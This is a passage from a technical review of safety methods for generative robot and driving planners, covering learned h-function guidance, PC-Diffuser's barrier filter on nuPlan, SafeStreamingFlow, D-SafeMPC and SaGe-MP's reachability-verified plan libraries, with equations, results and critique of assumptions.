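In practice $h$ has no closed formula, and *Steepest Guidance* (2026) notes that common estimates of the ideal push are biased. A widespread shortcut is to score the predicted finished sample, but *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding* (2023) explains that such methods lack the guarantees of the exact transform. According to a survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), it is still an open problem which distribution practical guidance samples from.

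Guo and colleagues learn $h$ from the unmodified model. They generate many samples, label each 1 if it ends in $S$ and 0 otherwise, and train a network to predict the label from the intermediate sample. Under squared error, the best prediction is the probability of ending in $S$, which is $h$. But the push requires $\nabla h / h$, and a good estimate of $h$ can have a poor gradient, so one version of their method trains a second network to estimate $\nabla h$ from how $h$ and the sample change together over short steps.

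If the error in $\nabla\log h$ is at most $\eta$ at every sample and time, and $g_{\max}$ is the largest value of $g$, they prove that

$$d_{TV} \;\le\; \frac{\eta\, g_{\max}\sqrt{T}}{2}.$$

Here $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the ideal and approximate samplers assign to the same event. The ideal sampler never violates the constraint, so the approximate one violates it with probability at most $d_{TV}$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $g_{\max} = T = 1$, the upper bound is 5%.

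An intermediate step in their proof gives a tighter limit on violations. It bounds another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, by $\tfrac12\eta^2 g_{\max}^2 T$. Because the ideal sampler always succeeds, the approximate one can fail with probability at most

$$1 - \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\,\eta^2 g_{\max}^2\,T\big),$$

which is 0.5% in the same example.

Both limits depend on a demanding assumption about $\eta$. In the one-number example, the exact push at 0 grows without bound as the remaining time approaches zero, so no network with bounded output can stay within a fixed error of it everywhere. Guo and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small average squared error along the ideal sampler's paths. But their training data come from the unguided model, and if only 1% of its samples succeed, the data contain few examples of those paths. They conjecture that a sufficiently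 flexible network would learn the function accurately everywhere.

The bound also omits the error that arises because the algorithms start from ordinary noise, while the ideal sampler starts from reweighted noise. This error is small if $h$ is almost constant at that noise level, and *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) proves that $h$ flattens as the noise grows. But the flattening leaves guidance with little information about the constraint early in sampling. The proof also assumes continuous time, whereas a real sampler takes finite steps.

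Errors in the original diffusion model change which acceptable plans appear, but they do not make the ideal sampler unsafe, because it conditions whatever distribution the model has learned on the constraint. Guo and colleagues bound this change by the model's total variation error multiplied by $3/(2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the true data distribution that satisfies the constraint. If that share is 8%, the factor is about 19.

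A designer would need to know $\eta$ to calculate either limit for a particular robot, and measuring $\eta$ requires the exact $h$ that the network is used to approximate.

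## PC-Diffuser: barrier constraints on the simulated drive

SafeDiffuser applies its barriers only to the plan, so Ku and Lyu apply the barrier condition to a simulation of the drive. Their system, PC-Diffuser, takes an unfinished plan, simulates how a car would follow it, slows the car wherever it would come too close to another vehicle, and returns the corrected drive to the diffusion model.

PC-Diffuser uses Diffusion Planner as its diffusion model, without retraining it. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe Diffusion Planner in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*. It imitates human drivers and denoises the paths of the car and the nearest vehicles together, so each sample contains both a plan and a traffic forecast.

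### One denoising step

At noise level $i$, PC-Diffuser does the following:

1. It removes the predicted noise from the current sample $\tau^i$ to get an estimate $\hat\tau$ of the finished plan.
2. It flags every vehicle whose forecast path comes within a set distance of the car's path. A flagged vehicle stays flagged until denoising ends.
3. It simulates the drive. A standard tracking controller steers a car along $\hat\tau$, and a safety filter limits the car's speed. The result is a corrected drive $\tau^*$.
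4. It adds noise to the corrected drive to get the next sample:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \bar\alpha_{i-1}\,\tau^* + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{i-1}^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_i\,\xi_i, \qquad \hat\epsilon = \frac{\tau^i - \bar\alpha_i\,\tau^*}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i^2}}.$$

After the last step, the car carries out the first action of the corrected drive and plans again. As in HardFlow, only the last correction determines whether the finished plan satisfies the constraint. The earlier corrections let the model adapt the plan and the traffic forecast to the lower speeds.

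The simulation uses a kinematic bicycle model, which describes a car by its position, heading, steering angle and speed. The car moves in the direction it points and turns at a rate that depends on its speed and steering angle. It cannot jump sideways, so the simulated drive has none of the isolated, unreachable waypoints that SafeDiffuser can produce.

### Slowing down without swerving

The barrier measures the clearance between two vehicles. Ku and Lyu represent each car by the line from the middle of its front to the middle of its rear, then take the shortest distance between the two lines and subtract a margin for the cars' widths. With a margin of 2 m, two cars passing in lanes 3.5 m apart have 1.5 m of clearance. Drawing a circle around each car would be simpler, but circles are too wide. A circle around a car 5 m long and 2 m wide has a radius of 2.7 m, so the same passing cars would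 count as colliding.

At each moment of the simulated drive, the tracking controller proposes a steering input and a speed $v_{\text{nom}}$. The filter leaves the steering alone and picks the speed that solves

$$\min_{v \ge 0}\;(v - v_{\text{nom}})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j\,v \ge -\alpha(h_j) \;\text{ for every flagged vehicle } j.$$

Here $h_j$ is the clearance to vehicle $j$, and $c_j$ is the change in that clearance per metre driven, which is −1 when the car heads straight for the other vehicle. Suppose $\alpha(h) = h$ and a stationary car is 12 m ahead. If the controller proposes 15 m/s, the filter reduces it to 12 m/s. A tenth of a second later the clearance is 10.8 m, so the limit drops to 10.8 m/s, and the car keeps slowing as it approaches.

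Ku and Lyu fix the steering because a filter that could also steer might push the car into the next lane, far from anything in the training data. The "PC" in the name stands for "path-consistent" and refers to this choice.

PC-Diffuser proves that the speed program always has a solution while the clearance is non-negative. If driving forward increases the clearance, any speed is allowed, and if it reduces the clearance, stopping is allowed. The standard theorem on barrier functions then gives forward invariance, which means the simulated car never leaves the safe set.

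### Results on nuPlan

nuPlan is a driving benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. In the mode that Ku and Lyu used, a car-following rule called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the surrounding vehicles. A scenario's composite score is zero if the planner causes a collision with a vehicle or a person, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Otherwise it depends on progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort.

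Ku and Lyu collected the 68 scenarios in which Diffusion Planner collided on Val14, a standard test set. They ran several safety methods on these scenarios with the same base planner. One method, MPC-CBF, is a predictive controller that has barrier constraints and is free to steer.

| Method | Collisions | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Classifier guidance | 74.29% | 0.15 |
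| SafeDiffuser, robust | 81.43% | 0.10 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 78.57% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 88.57% | 0.07 |
| MPC-CBF | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

In one example, a left turn across oncoming traffic, the base planner and the guided planner both turned smoothly into an oncoming car. SafeDiffuser produced waypoints that no car could follow. MPC-CBF avoided the traffic by swerving into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited and then turned.

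The percentages do not all refer to the same number of scenarios. PC-Diffuser's 10.29% is 7 out of 68, but the five baselines fit a denominator of 70, with 52, 57, 55, 62 and 55.5 collisions. The half collision is probably a scoring convention. According to the documentation of nuplan-devkit, the benchmark's software, a planner that hits a single object such as a traffic cone loses half of the collision score. The two extra scenarios cannot explain the gap, since guidance would still collide in at least 50 of the other 68.

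Choosing scenarios where the base planner failed also favours every alternative to it. Diffusion Planner samples at random, so a second run of the unmodified planner might avoid some of the 68 collisions by chance. Ku and Lyu do not report such a rerun. But the baselines would have benefited from the same chance, and they still collided in about three quarters or more of the scenarios.

Ku and Lyu also ran both planners on the full test sets. On Val14, PC-Diffuser had a composite score of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for Diffusion Planner. On Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenarios, PC-Diffuser scored 0.78 and Diffusion Planner 0.69. Val14 has 1,118 scenarios (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*). Raising 68 of them from 0 to 0.59 adds about 0.036 to the average. That is most, but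 not all, of the 0.05 gain, so the filter did not make driving worse on average in the other scenarios.

Planners without certificates reach similar scores. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.11 out of 100 on Val14 and 74.61 on Test14-hard for its own planner in the same traffic mode, and quotes 92.12 and 75.19 for PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules. *G2DP* (2026), which uses guidance, scored 8.4 points above Diffusion Planner on Test14-hard, nearly the same gain as PC-Diffuser's. The drop in collisions on the 68 scenarios is therefore better evidence for the barrier than the composite score is.

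Even so, the rise in the composite score is notable. The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) had a better collision score than Diffusion Planner on Val14 (94.01 versus 92.98), but it made less progress and had a lower overall score (81.37 versus 82.70).

### Ablations and computing time

Ku and Lyu removed one component at a time and reran the 68 scenarios.

| Version | Collisions | Composite score |
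|---|---|---|
| Full PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |
| Correction at the last denoising step only | 16.91% | 0.47 |
| Every nearby vehicle constrained, flagged or not | 11.76% | 0.47 |
| No tracking controller | 21.32% | 0.30 |

With only 68 scenarios, some of these differences could be due to chance. Flagging reduced the number of collisions from 8 to 7, though its effect on the score is larger because the filter no longer brakes for harmless traffic in the opposite lane. If the scenarios were a random sample, 7 collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate between about 5% and 20%.

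Without a tracking controller, PC-Diffuser's filter only changes the timing along the planned path and ignores how a car moves. This version still collided far less often than MPC-CBF, which accounts for how the car moves but can leave the planned path. This suggests that staying on the planned path matters more than any component in the table, although MPC-CBF also differs from PC-Diffuser in other ways.

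PC-Diffuser takes five times as long as Diffusion Planner alone if it corrects every denoising step, and 1.5 times as long if it corrects only the last. Correcting every step slows it to 2 frames per second, so a car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m while PC-Diffuser computes one plan. nuPlan's scores do not reflect this delay, because the simulation allows a planner up to one second to compute each 0.1-second step.

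### Why a car with an invariance theorem still collides

The theorem covers a car whose speed can change at once, among vehicles that stand still. The clearance $h_j$ depends on where both vehicles are, so its full rate of change is

$$\dot h_j = c_j\,v + w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the contribution of the other vehicle's own motion. Ku and Lyu's equations leave out $w_j$. The filter does compare the car with each vehicle's forecast position at every moment, but it sets the speed as if the vehicle were about to stay there.

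Suppose the vehicle 12 m ahead is driving towards the car at 10 m/s, so $w_j = -10$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the true condition would limit the car to 2 m/s, while the filter allows 12 m/s. If the car follows the filter's limit, it stops after 0.8 seconds, just as the other vehicle reaches it.

Adding $w_j$ to the constraint would not make the theorem hold. With 8 m of clearance, the condition would become $v \le -2$, so the car would have to reverse. Stopping would no longer satisfy the condition, so the feasibility proof would fail. No speed filter can guarantee safety against a vehicle that keeps approaching.

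Braking limits cause a similar problem. The filter first computes a safe speed $v^*$, then calculates the acceleration as $(v^* - v)/\Delta t$, where $v$ is the current speed and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step, without bounding the result. In the first example, slowing from 15 to 12 m/s within a tenth of a second means braking at 30 m/s². Even when the car starts at the limit, holding to $\alpha(h) = kh$ behind a stationary vehicle requires a deceleration of $kv$. At 15 m/s with $k = 1$, that is 15 m/s², about one and a half times gravity and more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Lowering $k$ to 0.27 would keep braking within nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s², but the car would have to start slowing 56 m away. Ku and Lyu restrict acceleration in an earlier formulation, but not in the speed program they run.

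Like SafeDiffuser's relaxed variant, the implementation also includes slack variables, which allow the solver to violate the barrier constraint. Ku and Lyu report that the filter used slack less and less as denoising progressed, and that a single correction at the end needed it more often. A plan that uses slack has no certificate, even though a solution always exists according to the theorem.

The traffic forecast can also be wrong. The model predicts the motion of the car and nearby vehicles jointly, so it may wrongly forecast that an oncoming driver will yield, and the barrier then allows the car to go ahead.

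A smaller gap in the mathematics is that the barrier is smooth only if the two lines have a single closest pair of points. Ku and Lyu call this the generic case because it holds whenever the lines are not parallel, but cars travelling side by side on a straight road are usually parallel.

*PC-Diffuser* attributes the remaining collisions to the simulator, saying that IDM cars sometimes swarm the planner's car from all directions and make a collision unavoidable. *nuPlan-R* (2025) supports the view that this traffic is unrealistic. It found that an IDM car would force its way through a junction without reacting to the planner's car. When it replaced IDM with a learned traffic model, Diffusion Planner's score on Test14-hard rose from 68.83 to 75.70.

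Swarming can explain only some kinds of collision, though. Under nuPlan's rules, a collision is not the planner's fault if its car has stopped or if another vehicle hits it from behind. The half-collisions in Ku and Lyu's percentages suggest that they used this at-fault score. If so, collisions while the car was boxed in and stationary would not count, and the seven remaining collisions happened while the car was moving. The head-on crash in the example above would not count either, because the car has stopped by the time of impact, even though the missing term $w_j$ causes the crash.

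nuPlan is a favourable test in one more respect. Dauner and colleagues explain that the benchmark itself executes plans with a tracking controller of the same type and a kinematic bicycle model. PC-Diffuser's internal simulation therefore closely matches the "real" drive, and the results do not show how well the filter would cope with a slippery road or a slow brake.

### Sampling in the robot's own time

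PC-Diffuser has to simulate a whole drive at every denoising step because its denoising steps don't correspond to moments in the drive. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) makes sampling time the same as execution time. Its authors include all three people who wrote SafeFlowMatcher.

SafeStreamingFlow is a flow-matching model whose network takes the robot's current state, the time, the start and the goal, and returns the rate at which the state should change. Each sampling step therefore gives the target for the robot's next moment. A feedback controller turns the target into a control input, a safety filter changes that input as little as possible, and the next sampling step starts from the resulting state. In closed-loop use, that state is measured from the robot, so the planner reacts to errors as they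 occur.

The filter solves one optimisation problem for each moment of execution, while SafeDiffuser solves one for each moment at each denoising step. For a plan in the large maze, that comes to 384 problems for the filter and 98,304 for SafeDiffuser.

A robot's motors change its velocity, so in the usual discrete-time model an input affects the position only two time steps later. Jang and colleagues use a barrier condition that looks that far ahead:

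$$\psi_k = h_{k+1} - (1-\gamma_1)\,h_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma_2)\,\psi_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the barrier value at time step $k$. The requirement $\psi_k \ge 0$ lets the barrier lose at most a fraction $\gamma_1$ of its value per step. The second condition stops $\psi$ from shrinking too fast, so that the robot starts braking early. In the maze, $\gamma_1 = 0.15$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.08$. If $h$ falls from 1 to 0.9 in one step, then $\psi = 0.05$, and the next value must be at least $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.92 \times 0.05 = 0.811$.

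Jang and colleagues' safety theorem states that if $h$ and $\psi$ are non-negative at the start and the filter finds an allowed input at every step, both stay non-negative forever. The theorem applies directly to the discrete-time model, without assuming continuous time as SafeDiffuser does, and it respects the limits on the input. They do not prove that an allowed input always exists. Ku and Lyu could prove this because their simulated car can stop instantly, but that argument does not apply to a filter that keeps realistic limits.

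This gap showed up in the large maze, where the solver failed at 0.125% of time steps and a few runs entered an obstacle. The filter on the racing track departs further from the theorem because Jang and colleagues left out the term that dominates the barrier condition at high speed.

The table gives the share of 100 runs that reached the goal without entering a forbidden region. RRT\* is a conventional planner that searches a known map.

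| Task | SafeDiffuser | SafeFlowMatcher | RRT\* | SafeStreamingFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 13% | 24% | 86% | 88% |
| Racing, Budapest | 0% | 0% | not run | 73% |
| Racing, Catalunya | 0% | 0% | not run | 99% |
| Warehouse | 34% | 38% | 56% | 51% |

The older generative planners ran without feedback in these tasks because they fix both ends of a plan and cannot easily replan halfway. Feedback accounts for only part of the difference, since SafeStreamingFlow without feedback still succeeded in 76% of runs in the large maze. Where a map is available, a conventional search such as RRT\* does about as well as SafeStreamingFlow.

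The gap between safe plans and safe execution is clearest on the walking robot Hopper, where every method replanned during the run. All of SafeDiffuser's plans kept the robot's torso below the ceiling, but the simulated robot rose above it in 85% of runs. With SafeFlowMatcher, it did so in 99% of runs. SafeStreamingFlow had no violations in 100 runs and scored 51.4 on the task, compared with 57.4 for the same planner without a filter. It took 7.3 milliseconds per action, while SafeDiffuser took just over a second.

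Feedback matters for this result. On the Budapest track, SafeStreamingFlow computed the whole plan in advance, and every plan stayed clear of the obstacle, passing 6 to 12 cm outside the forbidden region. But the car strayed about 17 cm from the plan, and 20% of runs hit the region.

The sampler starts from the robot's state instead of random noise, so each pair of start and goal produces only one plan. Jang and colleagues restore some variety by adding a little noise to the starting position. In one example, 43 of 50 plans then passed a wall on one side and 7 on the other. They also had to withhold the robot's velocity from the part of the network that predicts position. With the velocity as an input, the network learned to extend the current motion regardless of the goal, and success in the large maze fell from 89.7% to 5.8%. They tested the method only in simulation.

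### Predictive control at every denoising step

D-SafeMPC keeps ordinary diffusion sampling and makes the plan obey an equation of motion by optimisation. At each denoising step, Sayar and colleagues push the sample away from obstacles and towards the goal, along the gradients of a barrier function and a Lyapunov function. In the last 10 of the 20 steps they also pass the guided plan $\tilde\tau$ to a model predictive controller, which solves

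$$\min_{\tau}\;\tfrac12(\tau-\tilde\tau)^\top Q\,(\tau-\tilde\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s_k) \ge 0, \quad s_{k+1} = F(s_k, u_k),$$

starting from the robot's current state. Here $s_k$ and $u_k$ are the planned states and actions, $F$ is the equation of motion, and $Q$ weights the different entries of the plan. This amounts to a projection onto the set of safe plans that the robot can follow. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

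The guidance is meant to give the solver a better starting point. Earlier planners of this type start the solver from an unguided sample, and if that sample is poor, the solver may run out of time before finding an acceptable plan.

Sayar and colleagues state the standard theorem on discrete-time barrier functions, but their algorithm uses the barrier condition only as guidance. The projection requires only $h \ge 0$ at each time step of the plan. If the solver succeeds, the plan is safe at those steps under the model. The solver is not guaranteed to succeed again at the next replanning, because a plan may end with the arm moving fast towards an obstacle just beyond the horizon. The model includes moving obstacles, and so has the term missing from PC-Diffuser, but the planner must know their future positions exactly.

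The tests used a simulated Franka robot arm, with static obstacles in one scene and moving ones in three. The table shows how often the arm reached its goal while satisfying every constraint, averaged over 20 evaluations.

| Planner | Static | Moving 1 | Moving 2 | Moving 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| CoBL (barrier and Lyapunov guidance only) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.80 |
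| DPCC-C (projection without this guidance) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| D-SafeMPC | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.925 |

CoBL, which uses guidance alone, reached the goal in every evaluation in the static scene but satisfied all the constraints in only 5% of them. Combining guidance with projection helped most among moving obstacles, where DPCC-C often failed. The samples are small, and even 20 successes in 20 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The figures also do not separate collisions from runs in which the arm failed to reach the goal.

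Sayar and colleagues then ran D-SafeMPC on a physical arm with static obstacles, but they give no success rate for this test. They scaled the arm's dynamics to 5% of normal to keep controller errors small, so the test shows little about whether the arm would stay on a safe plan at working speed.

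## SaGe-MP: verifying the controller that follows the plan

A robot can hit an obstacle by straying from a plan that avoids them all, as SafeStreamingFlow's racing car did after straying 17 cm. Nath and colleagues prove a limit on how far the robot can stray. Their method, SaGe-MP (Safe Generative Motion Planning), takes one finished plan, adds a small neural network that steers the robot along it, and verifies that network together with the robot's equation of motion. It does not verify the generative planner.

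The verifier treats the numbers in a finished plan as constants, so the planner's size does not affect the proof, which would work equally well for a plan from a conventional planner. Nath and colleagues applied the method to diffusion and flow-matching models and to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial vision-language model that takes an image and a written instruction and returns waypoints.

### A controller that only corrects errors

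The small network is a tracking controller. At each time step $k$ it receives the gaps between the robot's current state $x_k$ and the next $N$ waypoints of the plan:

$$e_{k,j} = p_{k+j} - x_k \qquad\text{for } j = 1, \dots, N.$$

The controller computes a control input, such as a thrust or a turning rate, from the full list of gaps $e_k$. It only has to correct errors, because the planner has already chosen the route. Nath and colleagues find that 100 neurons or fewer are enough for this, and most of their controllers have two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

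SaGe-MP trains the controller by simulating the robot following plans for $N$ steps at a time and adjusting the weights to reduce the robot's squared distance from the waypoints. Penalties discourage states and commands outside the robot's limits. A single controller can follow many plans. The wheeled robot's controller was trained only on plans from a neural ODE (a network that gives a velocity for each state and time, which a solver integrates from the starting state), but it also followed Gemini's plans.

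Tracking also makes rough plans usable. The straight lines between Gemini's waypoints meet at corners that a moving vehicle cannot follow exactly. The robot cuts or overshoots these corners, and the certificate covers the path the robot takes, to the extent that the equation of motion is accurate.

### Reachable sets

The robot's motion under the controller $\pi$ is

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(e_k), w_k),$$

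where $w_k$ is a disturbance, such as wind, with a known maximum size. The reachable set $R_k$ contains every state the robot could be in at step $k$, given any start in a chosen set and any allowed sequence of disturbances. Computing it exactly is intractable for a robot under neural control, so verifiers compute an over-approximation $\hat R_k$, a larger set that is certain to contain $R_k$. In SaGe-MP each $\hat R_k$ is a box. A plan of $K$ steps passes if

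$$\hat R_k \subseteq S \;\text{ for } k = 1,\dots,K, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R_K \subseteq X_G,$$

where $S$ is the set of safe states and $X_G$ is the goal region.

A pass proves that the robot avoids every obstacle and ends in the goal, because the true reachable sets lie inside the computed ones. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls a failure inconclusive, since the part of $\hat R_k$ that touches an obstacle may contain no state that the robot can reach.

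Suppose a robot's sideways error is $e$ metres, the controller removes a fifth of it at each step, and the wind adds up to 5 cm:

$$e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.05.$$

If the error starts within 15 cm, it is at most 17 cm after one step and 18.6 cm after two, and it never exceeds 25 cm. A plan that stays at least 30 cm from every obstacle is therefore safe. Without the controller, the wind could add 5 cm at every step, and after 100 steps the reachable set would extend 5.15 m to each side.

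### Why larger controllers loosen the bounds

The verifier uses CROWN's linear bounds on the network, so it may prove only a weaker correction than the controller makes. Suppose the true factor in the example is 0.8, but the verifier can prove only that it is at most 0.9. The computed set then levels off at 50 cm, although the true error never exceeds 25 cm. If the verifier can prove only a factor of at most 1.05, the computed set keeps growing and reaches 150 m after 100 steps.

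Every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative loosens the bounds, and larger controllers have more of these neurons. In tests by Nath and colleagues, larger controllers reproduced expert behaviour more accurately and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed sets were larger. When Nath and colleagues directly analysed a neural ODE planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit, although the simulated paths stayed close together.

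Boxes add their own error. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 5° at each step, and the verifier turns its previous box by the same amount, then draws a new upright box around the result. Each new box must be 8.3% wider than the last. After a quarter turn, the box is 4.2 times as wide as the original square, although the true square has not grown. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes how this growth, known as the wrapping effect, compounds when a system runs in a feedback loop. Boxes remain popular because they are simple and scale well, and *TIRA* (2019), a toolbox for this kind of analysis, deliberately gives up tighter bounds for these advantages.

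Nath and colleagues reduce the wrapping effect by bounding each future state directly as a function of the starting state and the disturbances, without drawing a new box after each step. This requires a single computation that contains 100 copies of the controller and the equation of motion. A controller with 16 hidden neurons adds 1,600 neurons to that computation, and one with 768 would add 76,800.

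They also tighten the bounds by splitting the start set into smaller boxes, at the price of one verifier run per box.

### What simulation misses

A designer could instead simulate the robot many times and count the collisions. Nath and colleagues tried this with a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane and follows a 100-step plan past an obstacle. A million random runs produced seven collisions.

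At that rate, 100,000 runs would have a 50% chance of finding no collisions at all. The collision rate is also hard to measure. If $q$ is the true probability of a collision, an estimate from $n$ independent runs has a relative standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}},$$

or 38% for seven expected collisions. Reducing it to 10% would take about 14 million runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) identifies the same problem in tests of self-driving cars, where accidents are rare. A rate of seven per million can still matter in practice. A fleet that makes a thousand such flights a day would have a collision about every five months.

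Random disturbances also tend to cancel out. If the wind in the example above is uniformly random at every step, the standard deviation of the error settles at about 5 cm, so an error of 20 cm is very rare. But a steady gust at maximum strength pushes the robot from the centre of its path to more than 20 cm away within eight steps. The reachable set accounts for such a gust, while random simulation would probably never produce one.

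More directed searches can find failures with fewer runs. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model to generate trajectories that end in different kinds of failure. However, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

In the quadcopter test, the computed reachable set touched the obstacle. The set is an over-approximation, so it can touch an obstacle that the robot cannot reach. The contact therefore doesn't certify that a collision is possible, although Nath and colleagues describe it that way. The seven simulated crashes proved that collisions were possible. The reachable set was still useful because it caused the verifier to reject a plan that a few thousand simulations would probably have passed.

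### The library of verified plans

Verifying a plan takes minutes, so SaGe-MP does it before the robot starts. For a given task, map and start set, it builds a library:

1. Draw a plan from the generative planner.
2. Discard it if its waypoints hit an obstacle or miss the goal.
3. Compute the reachable sets for a robot that follows this plan with the tracking controller.
4. Store the plan and its reachable sets if they pass the safety and goal checks.
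5. Repeat until the library contains $C$ plans.

When the robot is about to move, the planner draws a new plan $\tau$ from the robot's current position. SaGe-MP then picks the stored plan with the smallest total squared distance from it,

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \tau^i_k - \tau_k \rVert^2,$$

and the controller follows stored plan $i^*$. The robot never follows the new plan itself, even if that plan is safe. The new plan only determines which stored plan the robot uses.

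This rule roughly preserves how often the planner takes each route. If the library has one plan to the left of a pillar and one to the right, and 70% of new plans are closer to the left-hand one, the robot goes left 70% of the time. In certified guidance, by contrast, the frequency of each route depends on how large a box the verifier could certify.

Robots used libraries of verified motions before generative planners existed. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) prepared 40 manoeuvres for a small model aeroplane and computed a "funnel" around each, a region that the aeroplane cannot leave while its controller follows the manoeuvre. The aeroplane received the obstacles' positions only after launch, and its computer then searched for a funnel that avoided them all.

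Their planner could also shift a funnel sideways, up or down to fit through a gap, as long as it still contained the aeroplane's current state. Shifting is valid because the equation of motion is the same everywhere in the room. Without shifting, the planner could not find a way to fly an aeroplane with a 44 cm wingspan through a hoop 90 cm across. If no funnel was clear of obstacles, the aeroplane cut its motor and glided to a stop.

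SaGe-MP as published has neither shifting nor an emergency manoeuvre. Shifting should be possible where $f$ is an ordinary equation of motion that does not depend on position, because the controller's input contains only the gaps between the robot and its waypoints. Shifting would let a small library cover many more situations. *PiP-X* (2022), a paper on another funnel-based planner, notes that a sparser library gives coarser plans.

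### How many plans the library needs

Nath and colleagues prove that a large enough library makes their method "minimally invasive", meaning that the robot moves almost as it would have if it had followed the new plan directly. Take a particular new plan $\tau$, and suppose that the controller can verifiably follow it and every plan within a distance $\delta$ of it. Let $p$ be the probability that a random draw from the planner lands within $\delta$ of $\tau$. Over $C$ independent draws, the probability that at least one does so is

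$$1 - (1-p)^C \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-pC}.$$

Every such draw passes verification and enters the library, so the nearest stored plan is at most $\delta$ away. If a change in the plan changes the robot's motion by at most $L$ times as much, the motion differs from the desired one by at most $L\delta$. To make this hold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the designer needs

$$C \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}.$$

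For $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is $2.996/0.05 = 59.9$, so 60 draws are enough.

The number of draws increases quickly if the designer wants a closer match. Suppose the planner's plans vary in three independent ways, such as the side-step around an obstacle, its timing and the speed. Halving $\delta$ then divides $p$ by about eight, so the designer needs 480 draws instead of 60. At about two minutes per verification, computing time rises from two hours to 16. If the planner takes a route only 1% of the time, the designer needs 300 draws for a 95% chance that the library includes it.

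The theorem's proof of close imitation also assumes that no disturbances act on the robot, although the safety certificate allows for them. The theorem covers only new plans that the controller can verifiably follow. It gives no bound for an unsafe new plan, which SaGe-MP always has to replace.

Nath and colleagues chose a start set from which a diffusion planner sent the planar quadcopter either above or below an obstacle, and they verified five of its plans. A library of just two plans imitated the planner closely, and the error fell as they added more. This is an easy case, since most new plans resemble one of two typical routes.

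### Safety with and without verification

Nath and colleagues measured how often sampled plans were safe without a certificate. The robot carries out the plan without correcting errors in open-loop execution, while the small controller steers the robot along the plan in tracked execution.

| Planner and robot | Plans | Safe, open loop | Safe, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, planar quadcopter | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
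| Flow matching, planar quadcopter | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot | 50 | not run | 16% |

The controller alone cut the diffusion planner's failures from 27 plans to 7. It helped much less with the vision-language model, because accurately following a path through an obstacle still causes a collision. Most of that model's plans were unsafe, even though its prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to cross any obstacle.

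Nath and colleagues compare these rates with a certified 100%, which covers every start in the given box. The figures are not directly comparable, because the percentages in the table include the planner's bad plans, while the certificate covers only plans that passed a check. A simpler system could simulate each tracked plan once and discard those that crash. For the diffusion planner, it would need only 1.06 draws per accepted plan on average. Verification adds protection against failures from starts and gusts that the simulation did not try, including rare ones like the seven in a million.

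Verification also rejects some safe plans, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones. The results do not show how many of the 119 safely tracked diffusion plans it would have rejected.

Another comparison used a learned barrier function. SafeDiffuser takes its barrier from a formula for the obstacle, but engineers sometimes train a neural network to act as the barrier for robots with complicated dynamics. In the comparison, a filter using a learned barrier was meant to override unsafe commands while a simulated wheeled robot followed a plan, but only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. Nath and colleagues explain that training enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states, so the condition can fail between them. SaGe-MP certified the same task for the whole start set.

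SaGe-MP was also tested on a real wheeled robot. Gemini used a photograph of the scene to plan one route that avoided all the food on the floor and another that passed over a burger but avoided the rest. In both cases the robot stayed inside its computed reachable sets. Two runs show that the method works on hardware but are too few to test the disturbance bound.

The verifier works with shapes and positions, so someone has to translate the instruction into a set of safe states and a goal. In the burger task, a plan that misses the burger can still be certified if the safe set doesn't require crossing it.

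### When the nearest verified plan is far away

Every plan in the library has its own certificate, so the robot stays safe even when the stored plan is a poor match for the new one, provided that the robot starts inside the verified set and the other assumptions hold. With a poor match, however, the robot does not behave as the planner intended.

If the library contains only routes to the left of a pillar and the new plan goes right, the robot still goes left. This may not matter if both routes lead to the same goal. But if the planner chose the right-hand route because a passenger asked for it, or because the latest camera image shows a wet floor on the left, the robot ignores that information. A small library therefore discards most of the planner's response to images and language.

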